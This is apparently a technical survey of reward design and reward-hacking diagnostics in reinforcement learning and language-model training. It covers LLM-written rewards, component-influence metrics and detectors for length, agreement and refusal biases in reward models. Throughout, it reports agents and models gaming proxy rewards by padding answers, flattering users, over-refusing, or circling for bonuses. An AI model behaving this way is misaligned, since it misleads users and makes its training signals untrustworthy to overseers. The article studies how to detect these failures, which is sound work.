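Researchers still use this kind of feedback. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses a small version of Eureka as a baseline, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reads the component statistics. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of such systems, shows one round of an actual Eureka run on a button-pressing task. The best of eight reward programs led to 89% success and the worst to 0%. The language model then revised the best program after seeing how its terms for reaching,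 pressing and centring had changed.

The benchmark also found that extra rounds helped less and less. Its explanation is that most of these rewards are weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. Only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly improved results, including giving the language model a summary of the feedback.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each component a credit score. The system keeps a pool of named components and builds each new reward from those with the best scores. The score combines the language model's judgement with the correlation, over training, between the component's average and task performance. The system also correlates changes in the two, allows performance to lag behind the component, and keeps the highest correlation over the lags it tries. If every new version does clearly worse than the best so far, the system returns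 to the previous pool.

This would help in the example, where progress has a low correlation because it rises as success falls. However, any two curves that rise steadily have a high correlation, whether or not one contributes to the other. A useless term that grows whenever the agent succeeds would get full credit. Correlating the changes reduces this problem, but choosing the best of several lags raises the scores again.

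On average, MLREF scored 25.2% above the best earlier method on seven tasks that the paper groups as locomotion. On ten manipulation tasks, it averaged 6.6% above the best earlier method but came first on only two. In a test on three tasks, performance fell to 63.9% of the full system's when the language model alone set the weights. Much of that drop came from a block-stacking task on which the full system's results varied a lot (0.313 ± 0.244), so the value of the credit scores is still uncertain.

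### A rule for high reward with low success

Wang and colleagues, who had a language model write the grid-world bonuses described earlier, compare the total with the success rate. After a trial run of 500 episodes, their rule raises a flag if the mean shaped reward (the task reward plus the bonuses) is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 0.2. If each success adds at most 1 point, successes contribute less than 0.2 to the total, so bonuses must contribute more than 0.3. The late policy in the example, with a total of 0.87 and a success rate of 0.15, would trigger the flag.

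The rule targets a problem called reward flooding, in which small bonuses at every step add up until they dominate the total. In DoorKey-8×8, a task with a key, a door and a goal, one generated reward gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so 25 steps earned 0.5 points. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.

When the rule or a similar one for weak bonuses is triggered, the language model receives a warning and revises the reward, up to three times. In one run, the first version of the reward gave the agent 0.01 points per step for holding the key, and the success rate in the trial run was 29%. The language model removed that bonus and later made other changes. The success rate in trial runs rose to 67% and then 78%, and the final agent reached 99%.

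The next table shows average success over ten runs with parts of the feedback removed. The last row gives the results for the full procedure. KeyCorridor is another grid-world task.

| Method | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No bonuses | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Bonuses written once, no revision | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revision with success rate and mean reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same plus a general list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
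| The same plus warnings from the rules | 97.6% | 86.7% |

More training doesn't explain the gain, since an agent without bonuses reached only 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8 after training for as many episodes as the full procedure. But most of the improvement over numbers alone came from the general list, which includes advice such as not adding bonuses at every step. The warnings added 10 and 16 points, but neither gain is statistically clear. On DoorKey-8×8, a single run that ended at 1% success accounts for nearly all of the 10 points.

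Two further comparisons weaken the case for the warnings. In one, the first attempt received the same detailed instructions as the revisions. Across three language models and two tasks, revision then changed success by between −5.6 and +15.7 points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the other, a method with the same number of model calls and training episodes as revision with warnings tried two rewards, picked the better one and revised it twice without warnings. It averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for revision with warnings, though these differences could also be due to chance.

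The flag may even hurt performance. When Wang and colleagues turned it off, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, with three runs each. They attribute this to false alarms, which are easy to produce. For example, one intermediate reward for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.5 points per milestone, so an agent that had learned to pick up the key and open the door would receive a full point before it ever reached the goal. The rule would flag this agent even though it is making the progress that the bonuses are meant to encourage.

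Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve this. Increasing it from 0.3 to 1.0 raised average success from 80.0% to 98.6% on DoorKey-8×8 but lowered it from 74.0% to 48.2% on KeyCorridor. These averages are very noisy because each setting had at most five runs.

The rule raised a false alarm in every round on two locomotion tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, where simulated robots run or hop forward. These tasks have no yes-or-no criterion for success, so the code recorded a success rate of zero while the mean reward was around 2,000. The language model responded to the alarms by removing bonuses that worked. On Hopper, the procedure averaged a return of 525, compared with 882 for ordinary training with the same number of episodes and no added bonuses.

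Wang and colleagues replaced the rule on these tasks with one based on the trend in the return, which warns if the second half of a trial run averages less than 90% of the first half, or if the two differ by less than 5%. This stopped the false alarms but didn't clearly improve the results. The new rule also no longer compares the total with the task, so it would raise no warning in the example, where the total rises from 0.55 to 0.87.

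### Which term rose, but not why

In the example, progress contributed 0.25 of the rise, but the total would not necessarily have been 0.25 lower if the agent had trained without the progress term. The style term might have risen only because stylish rollouts also tended to make progress, just as the unrewarded word "iron" spread through Prime Intellect's stories. How much a term adds to the total therefore doesn't measure how strongly it influences the agent's choices.

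A term can also rise without the behaviour it was meant to reward. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated humanoid told to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. With a reward from Eureka, the robot threw the package there. They argue that Eureka couldn't diagnose this because it received only numbers, and different kinds of failure can produce similar component values. Their system uses a model that can interpret images to check videos of the rollouts. On four humanoid tasks, its robots followed the instructions better than Eureka's, with a similar success rate. Another AI model judged how well the robots followed instructions, also from videos, so it could miss the same things as the model in their system.

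People watching videos can miss some things that measurements detect. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two people rated how well agents had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on simple tabletop tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks in which a robot assists a patient. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. It scored low on a separate reward based on human preferences.

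## Measuring which component steers the agent's choices

A component can make up most of the total reward without affecting any of the agent's choices, if the agent earns the same amount from it whatever it does. Suppose a delivery robot at a junction can take a shortcut across a wet floor or a longer route along a dry corridor. For each route, the table gives invented figures for the reward the robot can expect from each component from the junction onward.

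| Component (weights included) | Shortcut | Corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying switched on | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| On-time delivery | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Battery use | −2 | −5 | +3 |
| Noise | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Slipping | −6 | −1 | −5 |
| Wheel wear | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Total | 48.5 | 46 | +2.5 |

The bonus for staying switched on is larger than the total reward, but the robot would take the shortcut with or without it. Without the battery term, which contributes only −2, the robot would take the corridor. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same principle when many agents share a reward. Dropping the terms that an agent can't affect leaves its policy gradient unchanged.

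The total in each column is an action value, Q(s, a). It is the average discounted sum of future rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. When the reward is a weighted sum, so is the action value:

Q(s, a) = w₁·Q₁(s, a) + … + wₙ·Qₙ(s, a)

where Qᵢ counts only the future reward from component i. The split is exact as long as every Qᵢ refers to the same policy, the one the agent actually follows.

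### Why the agent preferred one action to another

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) calls the last column of such a table a reward difference explanation. Positive entries are reasons for the preferred action, and negative entries are reasons against it.

They also define a shorter version of the explanation for rewards with many components. It starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. The shortcut's disadvantages add up to 5.5, so the set is on-time delivery and battery use (4 + 3 = 7). The explanation then adds the fewest disadvantages that show why both advantages are needed. Slipping is enough, because its 5 points outweigh the 4 for delivery. The resulting explanation is that the robot takes the shortcut because on-time delivery and battery use together outweigh the risk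 of slipping, which delivery alone would not.

Juozapaitis and colleagues applied this to Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. A safe landing earns 100 points, a crash loses 100, using fuel loses a few, and shaping terms reward behavior such as moving slowly and staying close to the pad. When the agent was near the pad and chose between firing the main engine and doing nothing, the shaping terms for speed and distance accounted for almost all of its preference. The researchers had expected the risk of crashing to matter most there. They found that the shaping terms also dominated at other decision points.

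They take this as a warning that shaping has displaced the real goal. But Q is the expected return if the agent takes one action and then follows its usual policy, and an agent that flies well can recover from one badly timed choice. The crash component would then differ little between actions even if avoiding crashes had influenced the whole policy.

An exact potential-based shaping term doesn't favour one action over another, so its entry in the difference column should be zero. If a shaping term dominates the comparison, either it isn't exactly potential-based or the value estimates are wrong.

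Wrong estimates can make these explanations misleading. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), learned each component's value as if the agent would then maximise that component alone. In a small grid world, the HRA agent reached the square next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its component values included reward from collecting gold later as well, which taking the treasure would prevent by ending the episode, but the agent never went for the gold.

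Juozapaitis and colleagues update every component using the next action the agent would choose to maximize the total reward. They prove that the component values become correct if the agent stores a separate number for every state and action and keeps trying every action in every state, but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

### One value output per component

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to actor-critic methods, which can also handle continuous actions such as the force on a robot's joint. In these methods, one network, the actor, is the policy, and another, the critic, estimates the value of its actions. The critic normally has one output, but the researchers gave it one for each reward component and trained each output on its own component. They used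 the weighted sum of the outputs to update the policy.

They tested this on soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that adds an entropy bonus to the reward to keep the policy's choices varied. Their version, SAC-D, treats this bonus as one more component.

The simplest version learned worse than ordinary SAC. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a policy trained to maximize estimated value also favors actions whose value is overestimated. The simplest version took the lower estimate separately for each component. Suppose one critic estimates 5 and 1 for two components and the other estimates 2 and 3. The critics' totals are 6 and 5, but the separate minimums add up to 3, which is lower than either total. SAC-D instead takes both estimates from the critic with the lower total, here 2 and 3.

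Training several outputs in one network can also produce gradients for different components that conflict or differ greatly in size. To address this, MacGlashan and colleagues added an existing method, conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which reduces the weight of large gradients that conflict with the rest. It made the most difference on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Ant episodes rarely end in failure, so the critic had few failures to learn from and made very large errors on them.

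Across eight simulated tasks, SAC-D with both repairs did slightly better than SAC, though its scores varied more. It was also much slower. On one task it completed 26 training steps per second, compared with 142 without CAGrad and 174 for SAC.

### The influence metric

MacGlashan and colleagues define the ideal influence of a component as the distance between two actions: the one that the best policy takes, and the one that the best policy would take if the component were not in the reward. Measuring this would require training another agent for every component, so they approximate it. They keep the current value estimates, subtract the component from Q, and ask how far the highest-valued action moves. To avoid searching for that action, they then compare small uphill steps from the policy's current action:

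Iᵢ = λ·‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐ(Q − wᵢ·Qᵢ)‖

Here ∇ₐ is the slope with respect to the action and λ is a small step size. A component's fractional influence is its influence divided by the sum of all the components' influences.

A picture of three components illustrates the metric. The first has little influence because the second outweighs it. The second has a lot of influence because without it the policy would move towards the first component's peak. The third contributes a large value but is nearly flat, so the agent receives most of that value whatever it does.

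A version with numbers also shows a weakness in the metric. Let the action a be a steering angle between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right), with all weights equal to 1:

- Q₁ = −(a + 1)², which is highest at full left
- Q₂ = −9·(a − 1)², which is highest at full right
- Q₃ = 100

The total is highest at a = 0.8.

| Component | How far the best action moves without it | Slope at a = 0 | Slope at a = 0.8 |
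|---|---|---|---|
| First (outweighed) | 0.2 | −2 | −3.6 |
| Second (steers) | 1.8 | +18 | +3.6 |
| Third (large but flat) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The subtraction in the formula leaves only the component's own weighted slope. At a = 0, the fractional influences are therefore 10%, 90% and 0%, which matches the picture. At the best action, the slopes must cancel unless that action is at the limit of its range. The first two components then each get 50%, although removing the second would move the best action nine times as far as removing the first. This doesn't happen in the original picture because its policy is near the best action but hasn't reached it. The metric reliably identifies flat components, but it can overstate the influence of an outweighed component once the policy has settled.

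### Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker

On Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues averaged fractional influence over ten training runs. The landing reward had little influence early on, while the crash penalty's influence started high and declined. The shaping terms for position, angle and speed had a large influence throughout, which agrees with the earlier finding from reward differences. Several components never had much influence, so the designers could consider removing them.

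When the researchers compared each component's predicted value with the reward that followed, they found a different problem in the landing prediction, which went flat after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before giving the landing reward, and the agent's observations don't change in the meantime, so the critic's inputs didn't indicate how soon the reward would come. The researchers added an input that measured how long the lander had been still. In a separate test on successful landings, this cut the prediction error over the last 25 steps from 5.61 to 1.05.

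The predicted value of the crash component also sometimes rose above zero, although a crash can only subtract points. Capping the estimate at zero made it easier to interpret but didn't improve the policy. Both errors would be harder to find in a single total, because a total can be positive without being wrong.

The influence metric was most useful on Bipedal Walker Hardcore, in which a two-legged robot crosses obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward. The predicted forward reward was near zero, and the agent often stood still. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore started the falling penalty at a weight of 0.01 and gradually raised it to about 1. Over ten runs, these agents moved forward significantly more during the first 200,000 updates. SAC-D eventually learned good policies on both tasks without these changes, so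 the demonstration shows only that the changes sped up learning.

### Retraining without a term

Researchers can find out what a component contributed to the finished policy by removing it from the reward and retraining. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) does this with a language model that consults a poker solver. The reward has separate terms for choosing the solver's action, correct format and successful tool calls. The table gives the chips won or lost in a small poker game against two trained poker agents (NFSP and DMC) and a solver (CFR+).

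| Reward in training | NFSP | DMC | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | +11.5 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| No format term | +11.5 | +1.0 | −4.0 |
| No tool term | +9.0 | +0.5 | −5.5 |
| No action term | −58.5 | −72.0 | −54.5 |
| Original model, no training | −57.5 | −73.0 | −68.5 |

In the full run, the format and tool terms quickly rose to nearly 1, while the action term rose slowly. In a component log, format and tool use would therefore account for much of the early rise in the total, but removing either term barely changed how well the model played. This may be because the model was trained on 5,000 worked examples of tool use before reinforcement learning began. Each setting has only one figure, so differences of a chip or two could also be noise.

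These methods answer different questions:

| Method | Question it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Component log | How much of the rise in the total came from this term? | Saved component values |
| Reward differences | Which terms make this action look better than that one? | A value estimate per component |
| Influence | How strongly does this term push on the current action? | A value estimate per component |
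| Retraining | What would training have produced without this term? | At least one more full run |

How strongly a reward component influences the current policy can differ from whether the agent needed it to learn. A bonus that helps an agent find its first successes may have no influence by the end of training, even though the agent might never have learned the task without it. A term can also strongly influence the current policy and still be unnecessary, because the agent would have learned the same behaviour from another term.

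*Strategy Masking* (2025) tests a component's influence without retraining the agent. It multiplies each component's value by an adjustable number when the agent chooses an action, so setting the number to zero removes that component from the choice. However, the remaining values are still estimates for the old policy, so they don't predict what the agent would do after learning to optimise the new total, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out about changing the weights.

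### Where the split stops being informative

All methods based on component values need a reward that is a known sum of components. If the reward is correctness multiplied by brevity, the designers have to treat the product as one component. *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model rewrite a reward program so that it returns its components separately, which helps only if there is a reward program to rewrite.

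Correlated components are harder to deal with because the split is still exact even when it doesn't show which component steers the agent's choices. In the coding reward that Hu and colleagues used to test CorrGRPO, a program can compile only if its syntax is valid, run only if it compiles, and pass the tests only if it runs. The weights for these four achievements are 0.05, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.60. If avoiding a syntax error is enough to make a program pass the tests, all four terms rise together, and the explanation attributes 63% of their combined gain to passing the tests. That figure comes from the weights and doesn't identify a separate cause. Removing the compile term might not change any choices, because the other three terms favour the same programs.

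### Few uses in language models

Recent work mostly uses component values to explain agents or train them faster. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) adds when each component's reward is expected to arrive. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) uses component values to help a real two-armed robot learn tasks in less than an hour. In image generation, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a critic with a separate output for each of three rewards improved all three more than a critic with one shared output.

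Few language models are trained with a critic that has a separate output for each reward component. GRPO has no critic, and the usual PPO critic gives one number for the text so far, as *Start Classifying* (2026) describes. That number is the value of a state, so it doesn't compare possible next tokens. There is some renewed interest in critics, and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) finds that methods with a critic learn from fewer samples. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic with one output per preference, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It uses the separate advantages to decide when one preference may temporarily get worse to benefit the others, not to diagnose what steers the model.

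Under GRPO, the closest substitute is to split each response's advantage by component, as in the earlier example with correctness and format. This shows which component drives the next update, but not which one steers a choice partway through a response.

Even accurate component values might not show what steers a language model's choices. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three models on grid navigation and simulated online shopping. They trained a simple readout on each model's internal activity to estimate which available action was better. On the grid, the readout was right and the model's choice wrong in 34% to 58% of cases, and the reverse was true in less than 2%. In the shopping task, these figures were 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%.

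The readout was trained to find this information, so its success doesn't show that the model uses it. When Luo and colleagues pushed the internal activity in the direction the readout relied on, the effects on the models' choices were small and inconsistent. In SAC-D, the critic's values are more closely linked to the policy's choices because the optimiser trains the policy directly on those values. MacGlashan and colleagues expect a weaker link in methods that train the policy on the rewards it actually received, which is how GRPO works.

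## Finding hidden components inside a single learned score

Component logs, value splits and retraining without a term all need a reward whose parts the designers wrote down. Many language models learn instead from a reward model, a network that reads a question and an answer and returns one number. To train it, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, and people (or another AI model) pick the better one. Training then adjusts the network until the gap between two scores predicts which answer won:

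P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

The formula doesn't depend on why an answer won. If longer answers win more often, the network can improve its predictions by scoring longer answers higher, and the same goes for bold text, a confident tone or agreement with the user. Length then works like an auxiliary term that nobody chose. When a policy trains on the score, its reward can rise because the answers got longer, and the logs don't show length as a separate term.

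### Comparing answers of the same length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, estimated how much of such a rise comes from length without looking inside the reward model. They sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide. Answers in the same bucket have about the same length, so if their average score rises, the cause is mostly something else. The gain not due to length is the weighted average of these changes:

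non-length gain = Σ (n_b / N) · [mean score after − mean score before, in bucket b]

Here n_b is the number of answers from both models in bucket b, and N is the total across all buckets. The rest of the rise comes from answers moving into buckets with higher scores.

Suppose there are only two buckets, with 100 answers from before training and 100 from after.

| Bucket | Answers before | Average score before | Answers after | Average score after |
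|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.3 |
| Long | 20 | 1.0 | 80 | 1.1 |

The overall average rises by 0.58, from 0.36 to 0.94. The average within each bucket rises by only 0.10, so the non-length gain is 17% of the total. The other 0.48 comes from 60% of the answers moving from the short bucket to the long one, where scores are 0.8 higher. The arithmetic is the same as for a weight that changes during training, with each bucket's share of the answers in place of the weight.

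Singhal and colleagues applied the split to Llama-7B models trained with PPO on three kinds of preference data. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, which people compared. Stack contains answers to technical questions, compared by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which an AI model deliberately wrote better and worse replies.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens, before → after | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
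| Rise in score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the rise not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The share on Stack may be higher because those answers were already close to the length limit, which left the policy less to gain from writing more.

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few length buckets contained answers from both models. The WebGPT answers more than doubled in length, and a bucket with answers from only one model can't show a before-and-after change. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the average answer at 120 tokens. The reward then rose much less (0.20), with 15.1% of the rise not due to length and about 85% still due to it.

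The same split works for any feature a program can count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several style biases this way, counting paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold text. But sorting by several features at once soon leaves too few answers in each bucket.

### A reward for length alone

An obvious objection is that longer answers can be better, because they can explain more. In that case a reward model that gives them higher scores is right to do so, and the 98% isn't all bias. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate thing to reward. To find out what the learned reward adds, they trained policies on a reward that depends on nothing but length:

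R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is the target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of that length scores 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5. A panel of 12 simulated annotators (prompted OpenAI models) then compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won and the average length of its answers in tokens.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
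|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| No training, longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues caution that their simulated annotators may favour long answers, which would inflate both policies' win rates. But that can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT and RLCD the methods in the last two rows produced longer answers than the length reward with a KL penalty did, and won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the policy has to make its answers more descriptive to make them longer. If so, the length reward produced some real improvement,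 and the learned reward added little to it.

The match doesn't last if training continues. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) rewarded word count, with no target length, for up to 5,000 steps. Singhal and colleagues stopped at 400 or earlier. Kim and Seo tracked quality with a stronger reward model not used in training. The quality score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily, while the length reward kept rising.

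Their results also support the caution about AI judges. On one benchmark, where the starting model counts as 50%, GPT-4 gave a score of 67.5% to the policy trained on length. Two policies trained on real reward models scored lower, even though the length-trained policy's answers were repetitive and often off topic.

The bias towards longer answers was much stronger in the reward models than in their training data. In the WebGPT data, the longer answer won only 55.7% of comparisons. Yet among eight answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the model learned little from most comparisons and that the few easy ones tended to favour the longer answer. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, therefore favoured longer answers.

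Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones had mixed results. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation between length and reward but cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. It worked well on Stack, where the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the ordinary PPO policy in 57% of comparisons.

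### Training a separate output for length

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and trains their sum to predict which answer won each comparison. An extra loss pushes the quality output's correlation with length towards 0 and the length output's correlation with length towards 1. Another loss keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. The length output can then account for the comparisons that length explains, so the quality output doesn't have to. After training, the developers discard the length output and use only the quality output as the reward.

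This reduced the correlation between reward and length to −0.03, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. GPT-4 and a small group of student raters also judged policies trained on the quality output to be better than ordinary policies with responses of similar length.

However, the quality output still favours length when comparing two answers to the same question. The table shows its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer (about 66% of the test set) and on pairs where they preferred the shorter one.

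| Reward model | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN, quality output | 82.4% | 45.4% |

These figures imply that the ordinary model picks the longer answer in about 78% of pairs. The quality output picks it in about 73%, which is still more often than people do. The near-zero correlation doesn't show this because it mixes answers to different questions.

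Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found the same discrepancy in another published correction for length. Over a mixed set of answers, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Among answers to the same question, however, four of the five models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of those the preference was stronger than their length preference had been before it. GRPO compares only answers to the same question, so the correlation among those answers is the one to check for a GRPO run.

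ODIN also needs someone to name the unwanted feature in advance. If longer answers are better partly because they contain more detail, the output that the developers discard includes some of the reward for that detail.

### Rebuilding the score from readable features

Kim and Seo used their stronger reward model for a second purpose, which was to find out what it rewards. They wrote simple formulas from readable features, trained a policy on each formula, and checked whether the stronger model's score rose along with it. They started with length (the number of words divided by 100) and multiplied in further features one at a time:

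- the share of three-word sequences in the answer that aren't repeats
- the similarity between the answer and the question, as measured by a search model
- a separate rule for questions with a fixed answer, such as how many films a series has, which drops the length term and rewards similarity to a reference answer instead

The table shows the rank correlation between each formula's score and the stronger model's score during training, for two sets of training questions. A value of 1 means the two always rose together.

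| Formula | Anthropic-HH | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × non-repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| The same, with the rule for fixed answers | 0.99 | 0.97 |

This suggests that the stronger model rewards long answers if they stay on topic and don't repeat themselves, except when the question needs only a fact. A rise in this model's score during training could therefore come from those features alone.

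Although the formula reproduces the direction in which training moves the policy, it lacks most of what the reward model uses to judge individual answers. On RewardBench, a standard test of choosing the better of two answers, the full formula is right 59.5% of the time and the stronger model 85.1%. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because each covers only about ten points in training, and steadily rising curves correlate even when they are unrelated, as with MLREF's credit scores. The stronger model may also have its own biases, which a successful reconstruction would copy.

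### Flagging features that hacked answers share

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) derives the features from the data. Its method uses the language model's answers from before and after training, doesn't need access to the reward model, and works in three stages.

First, it recovers a reward from the change in behaviour. A new network takes five answers to a question, one from the trained model and four from the starting model, and learns to score the trained model's answer highest. The ideal score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, plus a constant for each question. If training with a KL penalty has fully converged, this logarithm is proportional to the reward, up to a constant for each question.

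Next, it splits the recovered score into parts. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, does this for the layer just before the score. The score is a weighted sum of that layer's activity, so it becomes approximately a weighted sum of features:

R ≈ c + ω₁·f₁ + ω₂·f₂ + …

where fᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present in the answer and ωᵢ is its weight. This has the same form as a reward that designers build from components, except that the features have no names yet. To name them, Beigi and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the passages that activate each one most.

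Finally, the method computes a hacking index for each feature. It takes the feature's average contribution ωᵢ·fᵢ on known hacked answers, subtracts the average on ordinary answers, and divides by the standard deviation on ordinary answers. The method flags a feature if its index is above 2 and its average contribution on hacked answers is positive.

Two invented features show why the subtraction is necessary.

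| Feature | Ordinary average | Standard deviation | Average on hacked answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Restates the question | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3 |

The first feature contributes more than twice as much as the second to the scores of hacked answers, but it contributes nearly as much to the scores of all other answers, so only the second is flagged.

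Beigi and colleagues tested the first stage on five known reward models. The recovered scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones. On answers that exploited a length bias, the method then flagged 22 features in four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding.

Adding up the contributions of the flagged features gives a detector for hacked answers. The table shows how often each detector scores a hacked answer higher than a normal one, where chance is 50%.

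| Kind of hacking | Reward being hacked | Simple rule for that kind | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial proxy reward | 72% | 58% | 91% |
| Length | 68% | 79% | 88% |
| Excessive refusals | 71% | 63% | 86% |

For length, the method beats a simple rule by only nine points, and counting tokens is far easier than training two extra networks. The method is more useful for refusals, where the simple rule does badly. It can also help repair a policy. In the test with an artificial proxy, where the true reward was known, further training with a penalty on the flagged features raised the true reward from 3.52 to 4.38.

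The main limitation is that the method needs about 100 to 500 existing examples of the hacking in question. It can show which features the hacking relies on, but it won't reveal a kind of hacking that nobody has noticed. It also runs only after training has finished.

The index can also flag features unrelated to hacking. If most of the hacked examples happened to be about medicine, features for medical vocabulary would have a high index. The method would also miss a feature that is four standard deviations above normal in 40% of the hacked answers and normal in the rest, because its index is 1.6.

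The recovered reward also describes what the policy learned, which can differ from what the reward model rewards. For example, a reward recovered from Prime Intellect's stories could easily favour "iron", a word that spread even though using it earned no reward.

### Bias in current reward models

Newer reward models have less of a simple preference for long answers, but length still affects their scores. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led a major leaderboard at the time. The test used many grade-school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded versions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the originals. A reward model without length bias would rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with or without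 the padding.

All five models failed this test. The oldest did no better than chance when the correct answer was unpadded, but usually scored it above the wrong answer when it was padded. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to score the wrong answer higher when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias toward long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. When a policy is trained on a model with this opposite bias, its reward can rise because its answers get shorter.

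Fein and colleagues also tested for a bias towards agreeing with the user. They took only questions that a reward model got right, and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The models also penalized doubt, and accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". Removing a single direction from a model's internal activity reduced the biases about length and doubt. This didn't work for the agreement bias, because the models also became less likely to agree with users who were right.

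When style and human preference conflict, a reward model's score can follow style. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected such conflicts from a large set of human comparisons of chatbot answers. Five reward models agreed with the human choice in only 20% to 51% of them. These figures are weak evidence of how often reward models are wrong in general, because the cases were chosen for this conflict. Four of the five models also date from 2024, but the newer one scored only 22.9%. The paper's correction, which adjusts the weights of a model's last layer, raised average agreement by 18 percentage points to about 51%, no better than choosing at random.

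To decide which biases to correct on a new set of answers, the method measures, among other things, the covariance between the score and each attribute, such as length or confidence. Measuring this covariance requires no human labels. By the covariance relation, measuring it on the policy's current answers could also give early warning of which attributes training is about to increase.

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using a leading reward model's score minus a length penalty as the reward. They ran each setting four times.

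| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they add words, and that reward models already prefer answers that sound sure. The rise in confidence fits this explanation. The fall in accuracy may have a simpler cause, since a model that writes less has less room to work out an answer. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

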